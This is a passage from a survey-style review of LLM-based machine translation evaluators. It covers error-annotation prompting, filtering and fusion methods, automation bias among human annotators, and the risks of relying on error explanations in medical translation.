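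In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an evaluator that they entered in WMT's 2026 tasks for predicting scores and finding error-free segments. It uses GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, and its prompt asks for neither errors nor reasons. The model reads up to 20 segments at once and scores each without writing any analysis on which it could base the score.

Garland and Berger tried six main kinds of prompt and measured how well the scores from each separated good translations from bad ones. They dropped the prompts that did clearly worse and, because several others did about equally well, favoured those whose results depended least on the exact cutoff between good and bad, and then the cheapest and fastest. On English–Chinese data from 2025, the chosen prompt did better than CometKiwi and xCOMET.

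This choice shows that a strong model can give useful scores without writing a list, but not that a list makes the scores worse. Garland and Berger give no figures for error-listing prompts, and a list would have counted against a prompt because it makes answers longer and more expensive. They also tested their prompts on only two language pairs with human annotations. Newer models may need a written list less than GPT-3.5 did, but a fair comparison would have to use both kinds of prompt with the same model and translations.

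A researcher could test the link more directly by editing the list before the model gives its score. Suppose an evaluator has listed the wrong dose as its only error and would give the translation 30 out of 100. The researcher deletes the entry and has the model continue from the empty list. If the score rises to 95, it depends heavily on the list. If it stays near 30, the model is judging the translation directly, and the list is at most a description of that judgment. The researcher could also add a false error to the list for a correct translation and check whether the score falls.

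### When a true reason is enough

One can reasonably ask why faithfulness matters if the listed errors are real. An editor who learns that the source prescribes half a tablet twice a day can check this against the German and correct the translation. It makes no difference to the patient whether the evaluator first reacted to the dose or to the terse style. Translation companies don't hold human annotators to a higher standard. MQM doesn't require them to give written reasons, and an annotator who senses that a sentence is wrong may only work out why afterwards.

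This is a good argument for judging error lists mainly by whether they are true, as long as the user can check each entry and acts only on what it says. Support is also much easier to measure, and the evidence from xTower and InstructScore suggests that it can still be improved considerably. Tan and colleagues tried penalizing poor explanations when training Remedy-R, which might have helped, but they report only the penalty's effect on the scores.

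The argument is weaker for users who also rely on the score. If terse style lowers the score of "Take two tablets daily", it will also lower the scores of other terse translations, including correct ones. A company that sends low-scoring translations to an editor would pay for unnecessary work and couldn't learn the cause from the rationales. Users who can't read the source language can't check whether the reason is true, so they have to trust the way the evaluator reached it.

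Even a list of real errors can be misleading if the evaluator reports a larger share of the errors in some translations than in others. Suppose it lists ten small errors in a translator's free rendering and only two in a literal machine translation that has just as many. Every entry is correct, but the comparison between the two translations is unfair, and checking the entries one by one would not reveal this. A company could test for it by putting the same errors into both kinds of translation and counting how many the evaluator marks in each.

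## Methods that filter, check or combine error annotations

An LLM evaluator can miss errors or mark errors that aren't there. Lavie and colleagues describe balancing precision and recall as a persistent challenge. Researchers have tried to improve error lists by changing the prompt, deleting doubtful entries, dividing up the work and merging several lists. Some of these methods give the evaluator new information, but others reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

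If an evaluator marks ten spans in a text with ten gold errors and five of them match, precision and recall are both 0.50. Deleting four marks at random removes, on average, two correct marks and two false alarms, so precision stays at 0.50 and recall falls to 0.30. A filter that deletes four false alarms instead raises precision to 0.83 and leaves recall at 0.50, but to do this it must distinguish correct marks from false alarms. A method that adds marks is useful only if a fair share of the new ones are correct.

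### Better instructions and demonstrations

A better prompt is the cheapest improvement because it needs no extra calls to the model. Popov and colleagues compared several prompts on English–Russian translations, using GPT-5.2 and any-overlap matching:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM, with its original demonstrations | 42.1 | 19.9 | 27.0 |
| Human MQM guidelines, adapted | 53.8 | 22.2 | 31.4 |
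| Human ESA guidelines, adapted | 54.5 | 26.3 | 35.5 |
| RATE, short description | 48.3 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| RATE, full definitions with short examples | 53.8 | 30.9 | 39.3 |
| RATE, short description and two chosen demonstrations | 49.6 | 42.4 | 45.7 |

The gold annotation also followed RATE, which gives the RATE prompts an advantage. That advantage can't fully explain their better results, because with GPT-5.4 the short RATE description also beat the adapted MQM guidelines on MQM data, by 2.7 points on English–German and 8.4 on Chinese–English.

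Demonstrations helped only if their annotations were good. WMT's ESA examples lowered F1, and examples annotated by a single expert made little difference. The examples that helped came from a pool of eight texts, each translated by 12 systems, that the linguists had annotated jointly. Popov and colleagues picked examples that covered as many error categories and severity levels as possible. Adding a third and fourth example didn't help.

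The two demonstrations raised GPT-5.2's recall by 16 points without lowering its precision. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gained 17 to 18 points of recall but lost 6 to 8 points of precision. On English–German MQM data, GPT-5.4 gained 6 points of recall and lost 6 of precision, so F1 barely changed. Replacing the Russian demonstrations with German ones didn't help either. These results fit the idea that demonstrations mainly teach a model how much to mark.

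### Correcting each error to see whether it matters

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, test each listed error by correcting it. The method has four steps, and the same model carries out the first three:

1. It lists the errors in the translation, using the GEMBA-MQM prompt.
2. For each error separately, it rewrites the translation to correct that error.
3. It compares each corrected version with the original, twice, to reduce the effect of the order in which it sees them.
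4. Software deletes every error whose correction did not improve the translation, and computes the score from the rest.

Suppose the evaluator marks "two tablets daily" in "Take two tablets daily" as a mistranslation and "Take" as too abrupt. Correcting the dose gives "Take half a tablet twice a day", which is clearly better, so the method keeps the first annotation. Adding "Please" to the original translation brings no real improvement, so the method discards the second.

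Lu and colleagues tested the method with eight open models on about 107,000 translations from WMT's 2022 data. The precision of the marked words rose for every model, but only by 0.2 to 1.4 points, from starting levels of 9% to 21%. They didn't report recall because it can't rise when the method only deletes marks, so their results don't show how many marks on real errors the filter deleted.

The filter improved the scores more than it improved the error marks. Accuracy at ranking translation systems rose for seven of the eight models, most for the smallest Llama 3 model (from 77.4% to 83.2%). Deleting errors at random made segment scores worse with every model, so the filter's benefit does not come merely from shortening the list of errors.

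It also makes the model write more than three times as much. Listing the errors took an average of 47 tokens per segment, the corrections another 96 and the comparisons 13. Using CometKiwi instead of the model for the comparisons reduced this output somewhat and worked about as well.

If the judge in the third step wrongly approves a correction, a false alarm stays on the list, as it would have without the check. Wrongly rejecting a correction is worse, because the software then deletes the mark on a real error and an editor never sees it. The same can happen when the judge is right but the correction is bad. Suppose the translation "Take two tablets daily" gives the wrong dose, and the model changes it to "Take two tablets every day". The judge correctly finds no improvement, and the software deletes the mark on the dose.

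Lu and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with CometKiwi's scores. Six of the eight models rejected fewer than 10% of the corrections that raised the score, but the weakest model rejected 35%. By this measure, the judges were more often too lenient. Between 20% and 43% of the corrections they approved did not raise the score, which may be one reason why precision rose so little. CometKiwi's scores can be wrong too, so these figures measure disagreement rather than mistakes.

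A model that checks its own work may also repeat its misunderstanding. For example, it may change a correct dose to a wrong one and then approve the change, so that the false alarm appears to have been verified. Lu and colleagues suggest having several models work together, but in their main experiments one model did every step.

A much simpler filter is to discard the errors the model rates as least serious, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This removed almost half the marked errors, while F1 for spans rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.35. The two versions weren't scored on exactly the same segments, so the difference may not mean much, but the filter needs no extra queries. MQM-APE also removes mostly minor errors, so to justify its extra queries it should outperform this filter, not just random deletion.

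### Rubrics: how to grade errors and what to look for

*RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) has the model score each error, for example from 0 to 100, instead of calling it major or minor. A rubric describes what the scores mean. Kim tested this with GPT-4o on Chinese–English translations in which the span to judge was already tagged, so the test measures how well the model labels errors, not how well it finds them.

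One test set had 500 translations without errors and 500 in which software had replaced a phrase with an unrelated one. With the GEMBA-MQM prompt, GPT-4o recognized none of the error-free translations. With the 100-point rubric, it labeled 67.4% of the whole set correctly, so it recognized at least a third of the error-free translations. Kim reports a recall of 0.116 for error-free translations, but this appears to be an average over three test sets, two of which had no such translations. The precision of "major" labels rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

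Some of this improvement comes from greater leniency. On a set where every translation had a real error, the rubric lowered the accuracy of severity labels from 53.4% to 50.6%. A 100-point scale with a more general description did much worse, and the model dismissed up to 62% of the real errors. Kim also chose the cutoff between major and minor errors that worked best on the test data, so the results would probably be worse on new texts.

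The rubric didn't help with error categories. About a tenth of the errors in one set were mistranslations, but GPT-4o with the GEMBA-MQM prompt labelled 43% of the errors as mistranslations. Kim found a similar bias with all the other prompts. Developers should be cautious about using these categories to decide what to fix in a translation system.

*Rubric-as-Experts* uses rubrics to tell the evaluator model which kinds of error to look for. The full MQM catalogue has many detailed error types, such as wrong numbers and wrong date formats. A longer list leads the evaluator to find more errors, but also to report more that aren't there. In one example, a system translated a Chinese sentence about cultural differences between China and the West as "the cultural context of the Midwest". Without a rubric, the evaluator marked little of what the human annotator had marked (recall 0.11). With a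 medium-length rubric, recall was 0.78 and precision 0.88. With the full rubric, the evaluator marked everything the annotator had, but precision fell to 0.31.

No single length suits every translation, so the method chooses one for each:

1. A small trained classifier selects up to three of MQM's seven main categories.
2. A second classifier, the correctness gate, stops the evaluation if the translation seems free of errors.
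3. Otherwise, the evaluator looks for errors with a short rubric.
4. Another classifier decides whether to repeat the search with a longer one.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B on WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, counted by word:

| Rubric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 53.6 | 27.2 |
| Short | 14.8 | 65.6 | 24.2 |
| Medium | 15.4 | 66.0 | 25.0 |
| Full | 10.9 | 76.5 | 19.1 |
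| Chosen for each translation | 22.3 | 69.8 | 33.8 |

All three fixed rubrics increased recall but lowered precision so much that F1 was lower than with no rubric. Choosing the rubric for each translation improved both recall and precision, and the extra information came mostly from the human annotations used to train the classifiers. When Qwen3-8B chose the relevant error types itself, without training, F1 rose by less than 3 points on Chinese–English and did not rise on English–German.

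The correctness gate also makes mistakes. It cleared 386 of the 1,664 Chinese–English translations, and 36 of those contained errors. Those 36 were only 6.5% of all the faulty translations but 9% of the cleared ones, so a company that published everything the gate cleared would need to know how serious the errors were. The gate also cleared fewer than a third of the error-free translations.

### Separate passes for separate kinds of error

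Another approach is to divide the work. In FACET, Kim and colleagues give each of the three passes different text:

- The accuracy pass reads a segment of the source and its translation.
- The fluency pass reads only the translated segment, so that differences from the source can't influence its judgment of the language.
- The consistency pass reads the whole translated document without the source. It lists every recurring name and term with all its versions, then marks those that don't fit the rest of the document.

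Each pass grades its errors from 1 to 4. Software merges the three lists and counts grades 3 and 4 as major. It discards grade 1 consistency errors, because the consistency pass often treated the same name with different grammatical endings as different names.

Adding the consistency pass to the first two passes changed the scores of 10.1% of the items but did not change the overall ranking of translation systems. Only 0.7% of segments changed error-free status, and all of those must have lost it, since a segment counts as error-free only if no pass marks an error in it. Kim and colleagues had no human annotations to show whether the changes were improvements. They attribute the small effect partly to the model's difficulty in keeping track of names across long documents.

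The third pass can still find errors that the other two can't. In one example, a Czech article describes a workshop that made metal files. The German translation calls it a brush factory in the headline and a grinding shop in the text. The consistency pass flagged the mismatch, but the accuracy pass didn't flag either name, though both are wrong. An editor who relied on the marks might use "grinding shop" throughout and leave the mistranslation in place.

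Popov and colleagues split the task between two calls to GPT-5.4, one for semantic errors, such as mistranslations, and one for errors of grammar and style. Compared with a single call, joining the two lists raised recall from 51.5 to 54.8 but lowered precision from 46.2 to 37.6, partly because the lists overlapped and contradicted each other. When a model merged the lists instead, precision rose to 51.1 and recall fell to 41.0. Both methods had a lower F1 than the single call. Splitting the task seems more promising when a pass gets text that a single-segment evaluator doesn't get, as in FACET.

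### Second looks and several models

Popov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 review its own error lists. In one version it could only add errors, and in the other it could also edit existing ones. In *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* (Yan, Ding and Wang, 2025), Qwen3 judged several translations relative to each other. This improved its scores only if it evaluated the translations first and then refined the result.

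The largest gain in the Yandex study came from fusion, which means merging several lists into one. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed the errors in a translation, and Claude then wrote the final list. A simple majority vote wouldn't work well, because the models may mark different words for the same error or disagree about its category and severity. These are the results on English–Russian:

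| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Major errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 74.7% |
| Self-review, adding only | 40.5 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 80.3% |
| Self-review, adding and editing | 46.3 | 52.2 | 49.1 | 76.5% |
| Three runs of one model, merged | 45.9 | 57.0 | 50.8 | 78.7% |
| Three models, merged | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 82.0% |
| Five models, merged | 42.1 | 62.6 | 50.3 | 84.3% |

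The results of fusion depend heavily on which model merges the lists. With GPT-5.4 in that role, F1 was 48.0, slightly worse than a single call to GPT-5.4, despite three extra calls. Fusion also isn't the best method for every purpose. Based on the errors it listed, it chose the better of two translations in 69.3% of cases, compared with 74.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

Fusing three models costs about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, compared with $85 for a single call to GPT-5.4. About $815 of this pays for the three evaluators, and the rest, more than half, pays for merging. One round of annotation by professional linguists would cost about $48,920. Based on how many major errors the linguists marked in these difficult texts, fusion finds roughly 800 more per 10,000 segments than GPT-5.4 alone. Each extra major error therefore costs about $2 to find, which seems cheap when checking a contract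 but expensive for product reviews.

The gain may not carry over to other data, however. Popov and colleagues used the same setup on five other language pairs:

| Gold annotation | F1, one call | F1, three models | Major errors marked, one call | Major errors marked, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, English–German | 39.2 | 39.7 | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| MQM, Chinese–English | 50.0 | 49.9 | 69.0% | 68.0% |
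| ESA, Czech–German | 28.3 | 30.4 | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| ESA, English–Italian | 19.4 | 18.2 | 74.4% | 78.5% |
| ESA, English–Chinese | 18.3 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 59.8% |

F1 rose clearly on only one language pair and fell on two. Those two have sparse ESA annotations, so some of the extra marks that lowered precision may be correct. Still, a company should test fusion on its own languages before paying 20 times as much.

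### More information or a different balance

The English–Russian results also allow a rough estimate of how good the extra marks are. For every 100 errors that an expert marked, a single call to GPT-5.4 marks about 111 spans, of which about 52 match:

| Change | Extra marks | Extra matches |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the lists from two separate passes | 34 | 3 |
| Self-review that can only add errors | 33 | 7 |
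| Merging three runs of one model | 13 | 6 |
| Merging three models | 20 | 9 |
| Going from three models to five | 17 | 2 |

These are net changes, since merging also removes some marks. Almost half of the extra marks from merging three models match an expert's, about the same share as in the original list. This is a real gain and suggests that the models notice partly different errors. Merging three runs of one model adds fewer marks, of similar quality. Only about one in five marks added by self-review match an expert's, and one in ten of those added by joining separate passes, so these two methods catch more errors but mostly add false alarms.

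The other methods also differ in whether they add information or mainly change how much the evaluator marks. Longer fixed rubrics and severity cutoffs do the latter. Classifiers trained on human annotations add knowledge of what annotators consider an error. FACET's third pass adds the rest of the document, although the benefit of this pass is still unproven. MQM-APE adds a little information by having the model compare two versions of a sentence. Marking more can still be useful, since a hospital may accept many false alarms to catch one more wrong dose, but a longer list doesn't by itself mean that the evaluator is more accurate.

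Even when several models agree, they may all be wrong. Suppose each of three models misjudges one translation in ten. All three would be wrong about the same translation once in a thousand times if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they all failed on the same translations. The true rate is probably in between, because the models learn from similar texts. For example, the four models that accepted Modern Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic made the same mistake, and merging their verdicts would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Adding a fifth model with the same weakness would not have corrected it, though a speaker of Egyptian Arabic could have.

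## What people do with the model's error marks

Someone who reads both languages can correct an evaluator's mistakes, but may also accept them. The tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it properly is called automation bias. An annotator may keep a mark on a correct phrase, or skim the unmarked text and miss an error there. For example, if the dose in "Take two tablets daily" is wrong but the evaluator only marks "Take" as too abrupt, a hurried annotator could keep that mark and miss the wrong dose.

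A professional translator can at least compare the sentence with the German, unlike a reader who knows only one of the languages. Being able to compare them matters even when there are no error marks. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), misleading errors in a translation made decisions less accurate among people with little or no Spanish, but not among proficient speakers.

### Annotators who start from the model's marks

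Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had 21 professional translators annotate English–German translations under ESA. GPT-4's error marks, produced with a GEMBA prompt, were already in place. The annotators could delete, change or add marks, and then gave each segment a score themselves. Other annotators had already marked the same WMT data without help:

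| | Marks per segment | Average score | Time per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided annotators | 0.45 | 81.8 | 58 seconds |
| Annotators with GPT-4's marks | 1.63 | 76.7 | 52 seconds |
| GPT-4 alone | 1.51 | – | – |

Almaghout and colleagues describe the difference as higher error recall, but measuring recall requires a list of the real errors, and these figures only count marks. The assisted annotators' total was close to GPT-4's, which would be expected if they mostly approved its marks, but also if GPT-4 was mostly right and the unaided annotators missed many errors, as WMT's annotators did in the English–Russian data.

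When GPT-4 had marked exactly one error in a segment, the annotators removed the mark in 28% of cases and left the segment's annotation unchanged in 62%. Zouhar and colleagues also tested for automation bias by planting obvious nonsense in some translations, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and leaving it unmarked. Annotators who relied on GPT-4 to find errors would overlook it, but the assisted annotators marked 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for the unaided ones.

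In the same test, however, the assisted annotators scored the damaged translation lower than the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for the unaided annotators. Nonsense is also easy to spot without reading the source, unlike a wrong dose. And the test covers only missed errors, so it doesn't show how often annotators keep a false mark.

Two other findings suggest that the annotators stayed alert. They edited as much at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not grow more trusting with practice. They also accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks in documents just before a planted error, but 73% in documents just after one. The best evidence that the marks helped is that the assisted scores correlated better than the unaided ESA scores with a separate MQM annotation by people who had not seen the marks.

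Annotators saved only about 10% of their time per segment. Zouhar and colleagues emphasize that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the lower figure counts errors that GPT-4 marked and the annotator only had to leave in place.

Skipping the segments in which GPT-4 finds no errors could save more. These made up 24% of the segments, and the annotators added no errors in 88% of them. When Zouhar and colleagues left these segments out or gave them all a perfect score, only one pair of translation systems changed places in the ranking, so an evaluation campaign could save up to 24% of its budget. The 88% may be too high, though, because the annotators might have missed errors where no marks drew their attention. Even if it is accurate, about one in eight of the segments that GPT-4 left unmarked had an error. This matters little for a ranking, but more to a company that publishes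 such segments without checking them.

### What a second look finds without a model

An annotator who reviews a model's marks also looks at the translation more carefully, which could by itself turn up more errors. Riley and colleagues can better separate the effect of this closer look from that of the marks, because they had professional translators review their own earlier marks, another person's or a model's. The models were GPT-4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt and a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers did not tell the translators where the marks came from, so attitudes towards AI should have had little effect.

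This table shows what the translators did, as percentages of the number of marks they started with. The first figure is for Chinese–English and the second for English–German:

| Marks under review | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 81 / 83 | 8 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 30 / 41 |
| Another person's | 62 / 67 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 21 | 59 / 55 |
| A model's | 48 / 48 | 23 / 28 | 29 / 25 | 174 / 202 |

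The translators kept fewer than half of the models' marks unchanged, so they did not defer blindly. They added 30% to 41% more marks when they reviewed their own work without help. If a study shows people a model's list after their first attempt, the marks they then add therefore can't all be attributed to the model.

The translators added so many marks to the models' lists because they normally found 2.7 times as many errors as the models did. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, GPT-4 instead marked over three times as many errors as the unaided annotators. Both studies used GPT-4 and English–German data from WMT 2023, so the difference is probably due more to the annotators than to the model. The rise from 0.45 to 1.63 marks may mainly reflect how few errors the unaided annotators had marked.

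Riley and colleagues also planted false marks in one document per language pair. They picked random words that none of three earlier annotators had marked, labelled them as major errors, and mixed them with a person's real marks. The translators kept 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, although the researchers had expected almost none. A few translators account for much of this. The median translator kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, while one English–German translator kept 78.8%. A model's false marks are probably harder to reject than these random ones, because a model tends to mark phrases that look at least slightly odd.

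To test whether the models' marks made the annotations better, Riley and colleagues compared them with annotations in which one person had reviewed another's marks. These are the agreement scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first figure is again for Chinese–English:

| Annotation | Same characters marked (F1) | Same ranking of translations |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 33.2 / 36.8 | 53.0 / 57.9 |
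| After reviewing their own marks | 34.8 / 41.2 | 55.3 / 64.1 |
| After reviewing a model's marks | 37.5 / 42.8 | 55.2 / 63.0 |

Riley and colleagues conclude that a model's marks improve human annotation without extra human labour. This is true in comparison with annotation from scratch, but the translators had already annotated the same texts once, so those who reviewed a model's marks were also taking a second look. They located errors slightly better than people who reviewed their own marks, but ranked translations no better. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the second look.

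Reviewing a model's marks took 12% less time than annotating from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German, but the translators' familiarity with the texts could explain some of the savings.

Popov and colleagues ran a small study with expert linguists, using error reports from their three-model fusion method on 600 English–Russian segments. One group annotated the segments without the reports, then revised its work after reading them, and its average rose from 5.60 to 7.04 errors per segment. Another group read the reports before it started and averaged 6.00. The reports averaged 8.09, so neither group simply copied them.

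The first group's total rose by 26% when it took a second look with a report, but no group took a second look without one. When Riley's translators reviewed their own marks unaided, their totals rose by about 19% and 31%, net of deletions. The linguists who had a report but only one look marked just 7% more than the first group had marked alone. These comparisons are rough because the groups consisted of different people and the two studies used different schemes, but they suggest that much of the increase would have happened without the reports.

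Most of the extra marks were minor, and only 0.11 of the 1.44 additional errors per segment were major. The first group's average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3, closer to the reports' 60.2. The linguists may have noticed real problems, or the reports' harsher assessments may have influenced them. Popov and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it measures how people revise their annotations, not whether the revisions are correct. Another linguist could check the revisions by judging the added marks without knowing which ones a report had suggested.

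### Translators who correct the text

Many professionals see error marks while editing a translation rather than evaluating it. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some translators saw no marks. Others saw xCOMET's marks, marks on words where the translation system's predictions were uncertain, or marks on words that at least two of three other translators had changed.

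No type of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Their speed depended more on the individual and the type of text. Two-thirds of those with highlights worked more slowly on biomedical texts than they did without them, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds worked faster on social media posts. Only three translators worked with each type of highlight in each language, so individual habits could have influenced these results.

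The highlights based on other translators' changes were meant to show the best that automatic marking could achieve, but their effects differed only modestly from those of the automatic highlights. More accurate marks alone may therefore not save editors much time. An editor responsible for the whole text still has to read the unmarked parts and consider every highlight.

### Readers who can't check the marks

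Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied people who had no way to check a mark. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish and asked them to imagine passing COVID-19 information on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 Spanish translations, the participants decided whether it was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. They decided first on their own and then with one of four kinds of help:

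- Error highlights were xCOMET's marks on the Spanish text, coloured by severity.
- An LLM explanation was a short assessment of the translation by Llama 3, in English.
- A back-translation was Google Translate's version of the Spanish text in English.
- A question-answer table listed questions about the English source. Llama 3 answered each one twice, from the source and from the back-translation, and a colour showed whether the answers matched.

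For the tablet sentence, such a table could list the question "How much medicine should be taken?" with the answers "half a tablet twice a day" and "two tablets daily" side by side.

Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. These are the participants' results in percent:

| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy with help | On safe translations | On unsafe translations | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
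|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 10.0 |
| LLM explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 13.3 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 80.5 | 62.2 | 7.2 |
| Question-answer table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 84.8 | 68.7 | 7.8 |

Error highlights were the only kind of help that did not significantly improve decisions. With highlights, participants recognized unsafe translations only slightly more often than chance. Someone who knows no Spanish can learn very little from a highlighted Spanish word, and some participants complained that the highlights didn't show what the marked words meant.

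LLM explanations helped people catch bad translations. On unsafe translations, participants changed 45 decisions from wrong to right after reading the explanation and 17 from right to wrong. On safe translations, their decisions got slightly worse, with 24 changed from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. The explanations seem to have made participants both better informed and more suspicious in general.

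Back-translations and question-answer tables worked best, probably because they gave participants two English texts or answers to compare. Participants could see that the dose had changed and decide whether it mattered. These methods can also fail, for instance if Google Translate introduces a new error when translating back into English. They also only suit people who know the source language, so they wouldn't help a patient who receives the Spanish text and can't read English.

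The study has other limits. About 18 people tried each kind of help, and the translation errors were artificial. Llama 3 is also an old model, and a better one might write more accurate explanations.

No one seems to have repeated this comparison exactly. The closest follow-up is *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026). Its 45 participants read English translations of French speech, so they could at least understand the marked words. They chose which sentences to send to a professional for retranslation, and a question-answering model then used the resulting text to answer a question. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence sent, so sending one of four sentences left 9 points. A wrong answer lost 6 points.

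| Help | Correct answers | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French speech | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

The highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because people often sent any highlighted sentence to the professional, which lowered their scores. Among fluent French speakers, the average score was 43 with highlights and 71 without, although accuracy was nearly the same. Each group had only four or five fluent speakers, so that difference could be partly due to chance. Han and colleagues also generated the highlights from a correct English transcript, which a real user wouldn't have, so highlights made without one might help less.

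### Confidence without accuracy

A wrong explanation can persuade readers who can't check its claims, because they have to judge it by how it reads. An LLM that misreads "zweimal täglich" ("twice a day") as "every two days" can still quote the source, translate it and draw a logical conclusion from its mistranslation. To someone who knows no German, the result looks like a correct explanation, because LLMs write equally fluently in both cases.

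Ki and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which explanations made users more confident but no more accurate, and a 2021 translation study in which back-translations had the same effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found something similar when an LLM suggested labels. They had 410 crowdworkers identify themes in conversations about health and local politics. On the health data, those who saw the suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they were no faster and did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

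Ki and colleagues' own results are more favourable to explanations. They asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and combined it with accuracy:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average of (+confidence / 5) for right decisions and (−confidence / 5) for wrong ones

A fully confident person scores 1 if always right and −1 if always wrong. LLM explanations raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.35, so they did more than make people more confident. Question-answer tables raised it from 0.28 to 0.49, and error highlights only from 0.16 to 0.24.

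Even so, participants couldn't tell how good their help was. They rated LLM explanations, back-translations and question-answer tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although accuracy was 7 points higher with the tables than with the explanations. They were almost as willing to use the explanations again (4.11) as the tables (4.22). A company relying on these ratings would have had little reason to choose the tables over the explanations.

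Attitudes towards AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI annotations of tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while sceptics overcorrected more often but were more accurate overall. The accuracy of the first few annotations had no lasting effect on how people treated later ones, so starting with a few obvious mistakes may not be enough to make annotators careful. These findings fit Riley's test, in which most translators rejected nearly all the false marks but one kept most of them. An organization that relies on human review could occasionally plant a few false marks to find reviewers who approve everything.

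### When assisted annotations become the gold standard

Deference also causes a problem if researchers later use the annotations to test evaluators. Suppose a translation has four errors. Evaluators A and B each mark a different two of them, and each adds two false alarms. Against a complete and correct gold annotation, both have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.50.

Now suppose that the annotator who produces the gold annotation starts from A's marks. The annotator deletes one of A's false alarms, overlooks the other, and adds one of the two errors that A missed. Three of the four gold marks now come from A, so A has an F1 of 0.75. B matches only one gold mark and has an F1 of 0.25. A's score is three times B's, even though the evaluators are equally good and the annotator corrected two of A's mistakes.

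Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect in their study of conversation themes. They used the majority vote of five people as the gold label. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although GPT-4's answers were the same. Llama 3.1's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The task was subjective and the crowdworkers had no special training, so the effect may be smaller with professional translators. But translation errors, especially minor ones, also leave room for judgment.

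A majority vote doesn't solve the problem and can even hide it, because all five people saw the same suggestions. Agreement between annotators, usually treated as a sign of quality, also rises when they all start from the same list. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the correlation between two annotators' scores, computed from their marks, rose from 0.33 to 0.67 with GPT-4's help, which the researchers attribute to the shared marks. The scores that annotators assigned directly also agreed more (0.53 instead of 0.38), but those annotators had just seen the same marks too.

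Testing a different model from the one that helped the annotators reduces the advantage but may not remove it. In the conversation study, Llama's labels agreed much more with GPT-4's than with those of unaided people (F1 of 0.62 versus 0.44), so gold labels that lean towards GPT-4 would probably favour Llama too. In translation, the same effect could make LLM evaluators in general look closer to human annotators than they are.

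The choice of evaluator can also affect comparisons of translation systems. GPT-4's own marks and the assisted annotations both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, which Zouhar and colleagues see as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model. They suggest using a different LLM to produce the marks, and advise against using assisted annotations to test evaluation metrics.

Riley and colleagues suggest having people review human marks instead for tests of error marking. This doesn't favor any model, but it requires paying for a second round of professional work, which model assistance was supposed to avoid. A research group with a limited budget could use assisted annotation to compare translation systems and pay for human-only review on the smaller set of texts it uses to test evaluators.

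## Relying on error explanations in medical, legal and official translation

A missed error changes a score slightly when researchers compare translation systems, but in a medication leaflet it can change what a patient takes. A false alarm usually only takes up a reviewer's time, so a hospital or court should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed error. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it doesn't reflect how much worse a missed error is. Serious errors are also rare in many documents, so an evaluator that works well will often return an empty list, and staff may start to skip the review when it does.

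### How many serious errors remain

Suppose a hospital's translations contain 50 major errors. In the English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 marked 74.7% of the errors that expert linguists had graded as major. At that rate, it would miss about 13 of the 50. If staff checked only the errors that the model graded 3 or higher on the five-point scale, the share found would fall to 61.3%, and they would miss about 19. Grade 3 is one level below major, so staff who checked only the errors that the model graded as major would miss at least 19.

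The same calculation with other rates from the study gives these results:

| Check | Major errors marked | Missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, merged | 82.0% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, all marks | 74.7% | 13 |
| One expert linguist | 65.3% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4, marks graded 3 or higher | 61.3% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 on Czech–German, all marks | 49.0% | 25 or 26 |

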